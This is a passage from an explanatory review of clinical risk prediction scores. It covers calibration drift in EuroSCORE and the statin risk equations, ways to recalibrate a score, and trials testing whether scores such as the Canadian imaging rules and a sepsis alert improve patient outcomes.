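A surgeon relying on the uncorrected score would have told the patient in the example that about one in ten such patients dies, when the real figure was nearer one in 27. Some patients might have turned down an operation because of that figure, and some surgeons might not have offered one. In 200 operations of average risk, the score predicted 15 deaths and about six occurred, so a surgeon could have noticed the gap in their own results. But they could have credited it to their own skill rather than to an outdated formula.

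An auditor could have made a worse mistake by passing a hospital with twice the national death rate. If a hospital did 500 operations of average risk in 2011, the expected number of deaths was 38, while the national death rate implied 14. At twice the national rate, 28 patients would have died, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) would have been 0.74. An auditor who treated 1 as the standard would have recorded a quarter fewer deaths than expected and investigated no further.

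Comparing hospitals with each other instead of with 1 removes much of this error, but not all of it, because the weights drifted too. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, re-estimated the weights over the same decade. The weight for urgency was fairly stable, but poor pumping by the heart's main chamber and surgery on the aorta in the chest both came to carry less risk than the original formula assumed. A surgeon who did a lot of aortic work would therefore have looked better than equally skilled colleagues.

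This mattered because the surgeons' professional society had been publishing risk-adjusted death rates for individual surgeons since 2005. Keogh (2006), in *Logistic, additive or historical*, wrote that neither version of EuroSCORE was still robust enough to compare individual surgeons.

### Treatment, patients and records

Better treatment explains a large part of the drift. Hickey and colleagues found that the intercept, the part of the formula that sets everyone's baseline risk, fell steadily through the decade. The same pattern appears among British patients in their seventies. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that their average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while the share who died fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

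The patients changed as well. From 2001 to 2011 their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share having bypass surgery alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Predicted risk should rise when patients are older and operations are harder, and the higher predictions can be correct if the score's weights are still accurate. But a score becomes less accurate if it describes the new patients poorly. The original EuroSCORE gave the same risk to a patient having one heart valve repaired as to a patient having that repair, a second valve replaced and four bypasses, all else being equal. This flaw mattered more as bypass surgery alone made up a smaller share of operations.

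A change in the patient population doesn't always make a score less accurate. In Dutch hospitals, the share of heart operations that were planned in advance fell from 75% to 54% between 2013 and 2019. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) found no substantial change in the performance of EuroSCORE's successor over those years.

Changes in recording are harder to detect because they look like changes in the patients. If staff start to record lung disease more thoroughly, the average predicted risk goes up although nobody is sicker. In the Dutch register, 30% of patients had no entry for the standard grade of heart failure symptoms and 20% had none for poor mobility, and the gaps were larger in the first two years. One cause was that the score assumes every patient has at least the lowest symptom grade, but doctors can't assign a grade to a patient who isn't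 breathless, so they leave the field empty. Some of the rise in British EuroSCOREs may also come from fuller records, particularly once surgeons knew the public would see their risk-adjusted results. The averages alone don't show how much of the rise reflects a real increase in risk.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

The remaining cause is the score itself. Doctors act on predictions, and their actions can change whether the predictions come true.

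van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example involving radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

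Invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group here.

| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months when all get radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that its model had improved.

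A calibration check does detect the change, because the model predicted 40% survival in the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. But a statistician who mistook this for ordinary drift might lower the prediction to 20%. The model would then be accurate again, and the new figure would seem to confirm that treating these patients is pointless.

A score can also look less accurate because it helped patients. If it flags people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the predictions look too high and the AUROC can fall. The 2023 preprint of the same paper sets out eight combinations of earlier treatment policy, type of outcome and direction of change in AUROC. AUROC rises in four of them, two with harm to patients and two with benefit. The preprint raises the possibility that poor results such as Michigan's for the Epic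 Sepsis Model partly reflect successful treatment, though that could apply only if staff acted on the scores early enough to prevent sepsis.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatment, then it has had no effect on outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients to whom it makes no difference. The proof covers a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are messier, and a score might stay calibrated because two changes happen to cancel out. Still, for a score meant to change treatment, unchanged calibration is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

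Most scores predict what happens to patients under the care they currently get, so they can become wrong when that care changes. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia model built to find patients who could safely stay at home. It gave people with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

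EuroSCORE's original data covered only people who had surgery, so they couldn't show how patients whom surgeons turned away would have fared. If surgeons then used high scores to turn away the frailest patients, the high-scoring patients who still had surgery would have been healthier than the formula assumed. That would have added to the overprediction, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

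### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

Statin prescribing shows this problem on a large scale. American doctors decide whether to prescribe these cholesterol-lowering drugs partly from a patient's ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. From 2013 the national guidelines used the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) to calculate that risk. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* reports that the first validation, published in 2014, found the equations accurate for people with a predicted risk below 7.5% but too high for everyone above that. The guidelines came to recommend a statin at the same 7.5% threshold.

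In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT to replace the PCE. PREVENT uses more recent data, adds kidney function and drops race as a predictor. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compares the two scores on about 298,000 patients. The two scores ranked patients about equally well, but the PCE had calibration slopes well below 1, while PREVENT's were close to 1.

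Statin use complicates PREVENT's apparent advantage. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 members of a Californian health plan for ten years. None had taken a statin in the two years before the study, but 49% filled at least one statin prescription during it. The table shows people with a predicted risk of 7.5% to just under 10%. Each equation puts somewhat different people in that band.

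| Equation | Patients | Predicted risk | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | All | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| PCE | No statin | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| PCE | Statin | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| PREVENT | All | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| PREVENT | No statin | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| PREVENT | Statin | 8.6% | 6.1% |

PREVENT was accurate for the whole group, in which about half the people eventually took statins. The older equations, the PCE, were close to accurate for people who never took statins. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the patient's risk without one, so on this evidence the PCE were more useful for that decision.

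However, Lee and colleagues counted people as untreated if they had no prescription before a heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription, so the untreated group includes too many early events and its risk looks too high. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this kind of error, known as immortal time bias. The true untreated risk is probably below 13.5%, but we can't tell from this comparison how far below.

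The 2026 American guideline replaced the PCE with PREVENT and lowered the treatment thresholds at the same time. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and calls it reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. The equivalent thresholds under the PCE were 7.5% and 5%. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the PCE's, so a threshold of 3% now covers about as many adults as 5% did before.

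A clinic that switched to the new equation but kept the old thresholds would have stopped recommending statins to many people. Someone with a PCE risk of 8% might have a PREVENT risk of about 4.4%, which is below both of the old thresholds but within the new range for discussion. Thresholds are chosen for a particular score, so anyone who recalibrates the score has to revisit them.

### Ways to repair a score

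The simplest fix is an intercept update, which adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, as in the EuroSCORE correction above. Logistic recalibration also multiplies all the weights by a common factor. A refit keeps the same predictors but re-estimates every weight, and a dynamic model keeps re-estimating the weights as new patients arrive.

Su and colleagues tried all of these on British bypass patients. They updated the scores with data from 85,297 operations and tested them on the next 42,649. EuroSCORE II, the official replacement from 2012, is included for comparison.

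| Version | AUROC | Calibration-in-the-large | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logistic EuroSCORE | 0.819 | −1.06 | 0.97 |
| Intercept update | 0.819 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.819 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Refit | 0.829 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic model | 0.829 | −0.05 | 1.01 |
| EuroSCORE II, unchanged | 0.828 | −0.20 | 1.01 |
| EuroSCORE II, intercept update | 0.828 | −0.10 | 1.01 |

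Updating the intercept, a single number, removed nearly all of the overall error. The old score was then better calibrated for these patients than the unmodified replacement, although the replacement ranked them by risk slightly better. An intercept update also needs relatively little data and leaves the published weights unchanged, so a hospital can explain it in a sentence. The American Society of Thoracic Surgeons does something similar by publishing a new calibration factor for its surgical score every quarter.

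Adjusting the baseline can't fix individual weights. Hickey and colleagues studied a decade of heart surgery and concluded that periodic refitting or a dynamic model was necessary. This is compatible with the finding that most of the error in the total came from the baseline, because a surgeon whose patients mostly have aortic disease also needs the weight for aortic surgery to be right.

Refitting a score requires data that include many deaths, not just many patients, and refitting on a small data set brings back the overfitting that the original developers had to guard against. Dynamic models reduce this risk by keeping older data in the calculation but giving them less weight. In Su's version, the model gave older information 1% less weight each month, so after 38 months the earliest data still counted for about 68% of their original weight. Reducing the weight faster made the predictions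 worse. But with a dynamic model, the advice for the same patient may change from one month to the next, and it isn't clear how anyone should validate a formula that keeps changing.

Replacing a score is the most thorough option and the slowest. For *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) collected data on 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries over 12 weeks in 2010. The old logistic version predicted that 7.57% of those patients would die, and 3.9% did. The new score adds a measure of how extensive the operation is. In the quarter of patients held back for testing, it predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did.

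Even so, the new score was soon too pessimistic in the Netherlands. van Dijk and colleagues applied it to 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. In each three-month period it predicted between 3.4% and 4.2% mortality on average, while actual mortality ranged from 1.9% to 3.6%. The O:E ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 and never reached 1. The average AUROC was 0.86, higher than in the developers' own test. Since the overestimate was there from the start and didn't clearly grow, it may owe more to differences between Dutch hospitals and the 43-country average than to drift. (At one Latin American centre, by contrast, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found two and a half times as many deaths as the score predicted.)

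### Machine learning drifts too

More flexible models have the same problem, because they also learn from past patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several models for kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Their developers trained them on patients from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. All of them increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUROCs stayed at about 0.75.

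Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, trained five models on data from British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and followed their accuracy from 2017 to March 2019. All five got worse on a combined measure of ranking, calibration and usefulness, as did EuroSCORE II. The losses were modest, and the fitted trends imply that AUROC fell over those 27 months by about 0.04 for a neural network, 0.02 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.01 for a random forest. Plain logistic regression was the only one of the six with no clear decline in calibration.

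Dong and colleagues also rank EuroSCORE II far below the other models, but that result is hard to believe. They report a calibration error of 36 percentage points for it. Its average predicted risk was about 3%, and 2.8% of patients died, so the error as usually calculated couldn't be much above 6 points.

### Who noticed, and when

People with access to pooled records found all of these errors. Surgeons and statisticians in several countries published evidence during the 2000s that EuroSCORE overpredicted deaths. The logistic version, published in 2003, was already predicting too many deaths in the British data from 2001. Keogh gave his warning in 2006, and the replacement came in 2012, 17 years after the developers collected the original data.

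The second round of correction has been no faster. The Dutch overestimate was present in 2013, and van Dijk and colleagues reported it in 2023. The EuroSCORE project says its score is subject to calibration drift and, 12 years after the 2010 exercise, needs recalibrating again. In mid-2026 EuroSCORE's home page still described the third version as coming. It also offered both original calculators, so a doctor could still use the 1995 risks.

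Researchers found the fault in the PCE much sooner, within about a year, but the guideline kept the equations until 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a ten-year prediction takes ten years to test in full. The 2014 validation got around this by checking outcomes at five years. Lee and colleagues followed patients for the full ten years, but those patients entered the study in 2013 and the results appeared in 2025, after the association had published the replacement.

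## Do patients fare better when clinicians use a score?

A score helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to make a better decision for that patient than they would have made without it. A score can therefore stay accurate for years without helping any patient.

A score can identify most of the patients who will develop a complication and still help few of them. Suppose 100 patients are going to develop a complication and a score flags 60 of them. The doctors have already spotted 40 of the 60, so the score identifies only 20 new patients. The doctors treat half of those 20, and the treatment prevents the complication in three. The score therefore has a sensitivity of 60% but helps only three of the 100 patients. The hospital also has to count any harm from treating people whom the score flagged wrongly.

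A score can also benefit patients without improving accuracy. Sanders and colleagues point out that it can change outcomes in other ways, for instance by bringing a decision forward. They also cite an analysis of many trials of diagnostic tests, which found no correlation between a test's effect on treatment and its effect on patients' health. An impact study is therefore needed to show whether a score helps patients.

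### What the trials measured

Few trials have used patients' health as their main measure. Of the 27 in Sanders's review, only three did, with outcomes such as symptoms or blood clots. Fifteen mainly measured what clinicians decided or whether the decision was appropriate, five measured the process of care, such as length of stay, and four measured diagnostic accuracy.

The result with the most trials behind it is for sore throat scores, which estimate the chance of a streptococcal infection that antibiotics can treat. Doctors in all five trials were free to ignore the advice. The pooled risk ratio for antibiotic prescribing was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). In a practice that gives antibiotics to 50 of every 100 such patients, that number would fall to about 43, though the interval allows for anything from 38 to almost no change.

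Only one of the five, a British trial of a score called FeverPAIN, also reported that patients felt better when doctors used the score. Their worse symptoms lasted a median of four days, compared with five under a policy of delayed prescriptions. Sanders and colleagues admit it isn't clear how a score could make a sore throat heal faster. The score may have helped doctors identify the patients who would respond to antibiotics.

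Three chest-pain trials had the best methods in the review, and all three had good results. In one, the odds of going home safely within six hours nearly doubled. In another, the odds of admission fell by 40%, with no difference in deaths or heart attacks over the next year. But each trial tested a package of changes that included the score. The trial that sped up discharge also repeated a key blood test after two hours, instead of the six to twelve in the standard pathway. A hospital could have adopted the earlier repeat test without the score, and the trial didn't measure how much that alone would have achieved.

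Other scores made no difference because doctors didn't follow them. In a Swiss trial of a laboratory score for feverish children, 41% of the children in the score group got antibiotics, compared with 42% of the rest. Had the doctors followed the score every time, the figure would have been 31%. (Whether they were right to override it is a separate question.)

The same rule can also work in one place and not in another. French doctors who used the Ottawa Ankle Rules as part of their examination X-rayed 76% of patients, compared with 99% in the control hospitals. In the Canadian trial that used the same rules to sort patients on arrival, X-ray requests did not fall, and the average visit was only seven minutes shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A negative result there didn't prevent an X-ray, because the clinician could still order one.

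In the French trial, three patients who had not been X-rayed turned out to have fractures, all of them in the group whose doctors used the rules. The researchers told patients to come back if the pain persisted but didn't contact them, so there may have been more fractures that the trial didn't count.

Most of this evidence is weak. Sanders and colleagues judged 20 of the 27 trials to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of six criteria. Clinicians nearly always knew which group they were in, which is hard to avoid when they have to read the score. Many researchers were also testing scores they had developed themselves.

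*Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care* (Wallace, Uijen and colleagues, 2016) is a broader review that covers some of the same ground. It found 18 studies of 14 scores. Thirteen of the studies were randomised, and 10 of the 18 reported an improvement in their main outcome. Five of the six studies of rules for ankle, knee and neck injuries found that the rules changed how doctors ordered imaging. But three of the four studies of cardiovascular risk scores, the type used to guide statin prescribing, found no effect on doctors' prescribing and referrals or on patients' cholesterol and other blood fats.

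One plausible reason is that doctors use an ankle rule to make a decision within the next few minutes. They use a ten-year risk of heart attack to begin discussing a drug the patient may take for decades, and many other things affect the outcome of that discussion.

### Two rules in the same hospitals

Even rules of the same type can have opposite results. In the early 2000s, a Canadian team led by the emergency physician Ian Stiell used almost the same methods in two trials at the same emergency departments. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, by Stiell, Clement and colleagues, reports the trial of a rule for deciding which alert, stable adults need neck imaging after a blow to the head or neck. The other trial tested the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a CT scan after a minor head injury.

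In each trial the team randomly assigned six of 12 hospitals to adopt the rule and compared a year before the change with a year after it. Doctors at the six hospitals agreed to follow the rule, attended an hour of teaching and received pocket cards. When they ordered a scan, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or write down why they were overriding it. The control hospitals carried on as before.

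| | C-Spine Rule | CT Head Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate, hospitals with the rule | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging rate, control hospitals | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Rate that earlier testing suggested was possible | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Request forms with the rule section filled in | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Forms on which the doctor applied the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
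| Scans ordered although the rule was negative | 40 | 141 |
| Important injuries the rule identified | 23 of 23 | 88 of 88 |

Imaging fell by 8 percentage points at the hospitals using the neck rule and rose by 6 at the control hospitals. Because the hospitals with the rule had started higher, some of the change could have come from both groups drifting back towards a common average. That is less likely given the next year's results, because the gap between the groups widened, which such drift would not explain. The team withdrew the reminders that year and kept counting without telling the hospitals. Among 5,800 further patients, the imaging rate was 53.1% at the hospitals with the rule and 61.7% at the controls.

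No patient in either trial is known to have been harmed because a doctor did not order a scan. The neck rule presumably reduced the time patients spent in a rigid collar waiting for an X-ray, but the team had to drop its plans to measure length of stay, satisfaction and cost after the funding agency cut the budget.

In the trial of the head rule, scanning rose by 13 percentage points at the hospitals that adopted the rule and by 7 at the control hospitals. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the rule increased scanning. A hospital that adopted the rule and looked only at its own figures would probably have concluded that it did, because it couldn't have known that scanning was also rising elsewhere.

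The rule itself picked out every important injury. Doctors' mistakes in applying it don't explain the failure either, since they made mistakes on about one form in six in both trials. Those mistakes are still surprising for such a short rule. *Physician Interpretation Errors of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010) counts them by criterion on 909 forms. Doctors got "age 65 or over" wrong on 18 forms. They most often misjudged whether the accident had involved a "dangerous mechanism", which they ticked wrongly 71 times and overlooked 27 times.

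That pattern might mean that doctors deliberately misapplied the rule to justify a scan they already wanted, and the C-Spine paper raises this possibility for the errors in its own study. On the head rule's other six criteria, though, doctors missed a risk that was present more often (71 times) than they recorded one that was absent (48 times). If they were deliberately misapplying the rule, they did it with the criterion that left the most room for opinion.

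The trials differed more in how often doctors scanned patients despite a negative result. They did so on about 2% of completed forms for the neck rule and 16% for the head rule. Without those 141 head scans, the scanning rate at hospitals using the head rule would have been about 67% instead of 76%. That is below the controls' 74% but above the hospitals' own starting rate of 62.8%.

The team offered several explanations. The hospitals were already scanning about as few patients as the rule would allow. CT scanners had become easier to access, and in a crowded department a scan can seem like the quickest way to send someone home. Some doctors thought even trivial findings were worth recording, and many said they could bypass the form without consequences.

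Doctors could presumably get round the neck form too, so that explanation doesn't account for the difference between the trials' results. A lack of room for improvement does, because the head hospitals started less than half a point above the rate that earlier testing had suggested was possible, while the neck hospitals started 6 points above theirs. But this can explain only why scanning didn't fall, not why it rose. Easier access to scanners is a better explanation for the rise, because it would have affected the control hospitals as well.

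The type of hospital also mattered, but in opposite ways for the two rules. With the neck rule, imaging fell most at community hospitals, by 18% in relative terms, about twice the fall at teaching hospitals. For the head rule, Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw (2010), in *Computed Tomography Rates of the 4,531 Head Injury Study Patients*, report the steepest rise in scanning at the community hospitals that had adopted it, from 62.0% to 83.2%. There were only three such hospitals, so one unusual site could account for much of the rise, and one hospital with the rule did reach a scanning rate of 94%.

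### A probability or a recommendation

Both Canadian rules gave the doctor an instruction. A Dutch team compared giving an instruction with showing only the risk, using one model at one hospital, the University Medical Center Utrecht. The model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery from seven facts, including sex, smoking, the type of operation and a history of motion sickness. Anaesthetists can give preventive drugs, called antiemetics, before the patient wakes.

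In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomised 79 anaesthetists. Half of them saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea or vomiting on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice on treatment. The analysis covers 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients. Those who saw the risk gave about twice as many preventive treatments and targeted them better to high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients felt sick or vomited within 24 hours, compared with 43% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

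This trial shows the gap between clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. It would have looked like a clear success if it had measured only prescribing, as many of the trials in Sanders's review did.

The researchers suspected that the model, the doctors and the drugs all contributed to the result. The model's AUROC was only 0.68. Anaesthetists had four preventive options but seldom used more than two, even for high-risk patients. The drugs had worked well in earlier trials, but those trials often studied selected groups, such as women having keyhole surgery, and the drugs may work less well for surgical patients in general. Anaesthetists in the control group were also giving more drugs to higher-risk patients without the model.

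The team then tried again, adding a treatment recommendation to each risk estimate. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, compared 1,483 patients before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs each, and this time fewer patients were sick (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). Applied to the 43% of patients who were sick in the earlier trial's control group, that odds ratio would lower the rate to about 31%.

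The recommendation may have made the difference. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) lean towards that explanation in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, and the anaesthetists' own accounts support it. In interviews and a survey, they said that turning a bare probability into a decision was hard work, particularly because they usually made such decisions by intuition. Kappen (2016) adds that using a predicted risk takes a lot of attention, which is scarce in a busy operating theatre.

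But the second study had no randomised control group, and 34 of its 42 senior anaesthetists had taken part in the first trial and received its results. They had just learned that their extra drugs hadn't worked, which might have persuaded them to give more regardless of what the screen recommended. Unlike the second study, the first also included many patients who went home the same day.

A simpler explanation may be that patients did better because they got more drugs. In that case, giving everyone two or three drugs might work as well without a model. The 2015 paper comes close to this view when it concludes that a hospital that wants to eliminate the problem must use the drugs more liberally and set lower thresholds. Neither study included a group in which everyone got the same generous treatment.

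### A sepsis alert that staff had to answer

Nausea is unpleasant but brief. The largest trial of whether a simple score can prevent deaths is SCREEN, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, ran at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert used qSOFA, which gives one point for each of three signs:

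- a systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less
- a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute or more
- any reduction in alertness, meaning a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale

The hospitals' software added up the points from the nurses' routine records and raised an alert if a patient scored two or more within 12 hours. CURB-65 uses much the same signs, with stricter limits for blood pressure and breathing.

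Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, set out in advance the procedures that would accompany the alert. A pop-up asked the bedside nurse to notify a doctor and record that the doctor had received the message. When the doctor opened the patient's file, another pop-up asked for an assessment and whether the patient appeared to have sepsis. If the doctor put off answering, the pop-up reappeared the next time they opened the file. The nurse in charge of the ward received a sound alert on a mobile device. Managers could see how many alerts each ward had answered and how quickly, and received reports every two weeks. Staff attended training sessions before their ward joined.

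Arabi and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. The software calculated the score on all 45 wards from the start but kept the alerts hidden. Every two months, staff on five more wards began to see them.

The plan for the trial shows how many things had to go right. From past records, the team expected 18.3% of patients to trigger an alert and 8.16% of those to die in hospital within 90 days, compared with 2% of the rest:

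0.183 × 8.16% + 0.817 × 2% ≈ 3.13%

They then assumed that 90% of the deaths among patients with an alert would be in people who really had sepsis, and that earlier treatment would prevent half of those deaths:

0.183 × 8.16% × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67%

They hoped to reduce deaths from 3.13% to 2.46% of all patients, which optimistically assumed that a pop-up would prevent half the deaths from sepsis.

The trial covered 60,055 patients. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment for ward and date, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, this is equivalent to preventing one death for every 206 patients screened.

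Raw and adjusted results differ this much because of the study design and the pandemic. Wards moved from hidden to visible alerts over time, so patients with visible alerts mostly came later, when patients were sicker. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts, and more had weakened immune systems. A relative risk of 0.85 implies that about 3.7% of this sicker group would have died without the alerts.

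Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* dismisses the benefit as minuscule because the raw difference was 0.1 percentage points. That is the wrong figure to use, and the essay also gets its direction wrong, since the raw death rate was higher with the alerts. Readers who replied argued more convincingly that a stepped-wedge trial has to adjust for time, and that saving one life per 200 admissions would be a large effect for a pop-up alert. The essay's stronger objection is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counts as a survivor.

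It is harder to tell whether the adjustment fully accounted for the pandemic, which changed which patients were on the wards, how doctors treated them and which wards stayed open. The trial's own figures give some reason for doubt, because the implied number of deaths prevented is large relative to the number of extra patients treated. One death prevented per 206 patients would be about 143 deaths among the 29,442 patients with visible alerts. Of those patients, 4,299 triggered an alert, and doctors ordered intravenous fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of them, compared with 6.8% when the alert was hidden. That is about 330 extra patients given fluids. About 370 extra patients started new antibiotics at some point during their stay.

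It would be surprising if so few additional treatments had saved 143 lives. Some of the benefit could have come from sooner treatment of patients who would have been treated anyway, or from doctors noticing something else when they visited the bedside. The true effect may also be smaller than 15%. One of the readers who defended the adjustment noted that outcomes seemed to improve even among patients who never triggered an alert, which is hard to attribute to the alert.

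The alerts also had side effects. The adjusted figures in the table are odds ratios, except the one for drugs to raise blood pressure, which is a relative risk.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
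| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, so we would expect a rise if the alerts led to more prescribing. The increase in kidney treatment is larger, at roughly one extra patient in 140. Some of those patients may have needed it only because they survived long enough. The evidence for these harms comes from the same trial as the lower death rate, with similar adjustments, so anyone who accepts that result should take the harms seriously too.

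Before SCREEN, two small trials of sepsis alerts in intensive care had found no benefit, nor had trials of alerts for general deterioration on ordinary wards. The intensive care trials had fewer than 500 patients each, far fewer than SCREEN, and could easily have missed an effect as large as SCREEN's. On balance, SCREEN is good evidence that a three-item score, with a well-organised response, can reduce deaths in hospital. The size of the reduction is much less certain, and repeating the trial outside a pandemic would be very useful.

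### What the successful trials have in common

No trial has varied the factors behind a score's success one at a time, so the evidence for each factor comes from comparing trials that also differed in other ways.

The best-supported condition for a score to help patients is that current practice leaves room for improvement. This is close to true by definition, and it fits both Canadian trials and the first Utrecht trial, whose control group was already matching drugs to risk. Sanders and colleagues make the same point about chest pain, where a score may prevent fewer admissions in a country that already admits few such patients. Before adopting a score, a hospital can check this by using old records to compare what its clinicians did with what the score would have recommended.

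A score's benefit also depends on whether the action it recommends works, which gives an advantage to scores that recommend doing less. To show that a doctor can safely skip a neck X-ray, researchers need only show that the rule hardly ever misses an injury. Across the three studies that developed, tested and introduced the C-Spine Rule, it caught 99.7% of 380 injuries. A score that recommends more treatment helps only if the treatment works in ordinary patients, and the antiemetics in Utrecht may not have worked. This may be why so many of the successes in both reviews involve fewer X-rays, antibiotics or admissions.

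A score that recommends an action probably helps more than one that gives only a probability, but the only direct evidence comes from the two Utrecht studies, which also differed in other ways. The trials in Sanders's review can't settle the question, because nearly all of them tested scores that gave recommendations. The poor results for cardiovascular risk scores would be consistent with an advantage for recommendations if those scores mostly reported a risk and left doctors to decide what to do. Even with a clear recommendation, doctors can still order a scan that the rule advises against, as the head rule shows.

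Readability doesn't distinguish the scores that succeeded from those that failed. Both Canadian rules, qSOFA and the nausea model have published formulas, and anyone can work out the first three by hand. These trials compared care with and without a score, so they can't show whether the same clinicians would have done better or worse with an equally accurate proprietary model.

The evidence for requiring clinicians to respond to a score is mixed. When alerts were visible in SCREEN, nurses and doctors each acknowledged them for nearly three-quarters of the patients who triggered one, and an alert that staff ignored probably could not have saved anyone. In two Argentine trials, doctors had to follow a pneumonia score's advice for every child. Antibiotic prescribing fell, and bad outcomes were no more common. But scanning rose with the head rule, which also had a compulsory form. At the neck-rule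 hospitals, imaging stayed down for a year after the team removed the forms, so something else was keeping it low by then.

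## What happens when a score is withdrawn?

Hospitals use many scores that nobody tested in a trial before adopting them. By the time researchers want to compare care with and without such a score, every ward already uses it. They can still make the comparison by running a disinvestment trial, in which they withdraw the score from some wards. The clearest examples involve the forms nurses use to rate each new patient's risk of falling.

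### How a withdrawal trial works

Removing a fall score and counting the falls can show whether the score is worth keeping, which another accuracy study can't. A score can look less accurate because nurses protected the patients it flagged, and it can stay accurate without changing anyone's care. Fenwick (2010), in *Identifying risk*, also considers sensitivity and specificity a flawed test of scores for pressure ulcers (sores that develop where body weight presses on the skin), because a patient can be at risk without ever developing one.

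The usual aim is to show that patients do no worse without the score. A difference that isn't statistically significant can't show this, because a very small trial would nearly always produce one. So the researchers decide in advance how much extra harm they would accept, and call this the non-inferiority margin, M. For falls per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient in hospital for one day), removal passes the test if:

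upper 95% confidence limit of (fall rate without the score − fall rate with it) < M

A small trial has a wide confidence interval and will probably fail this test. But if M is too large, a harmful change can pass.

### Two trials of fall scores

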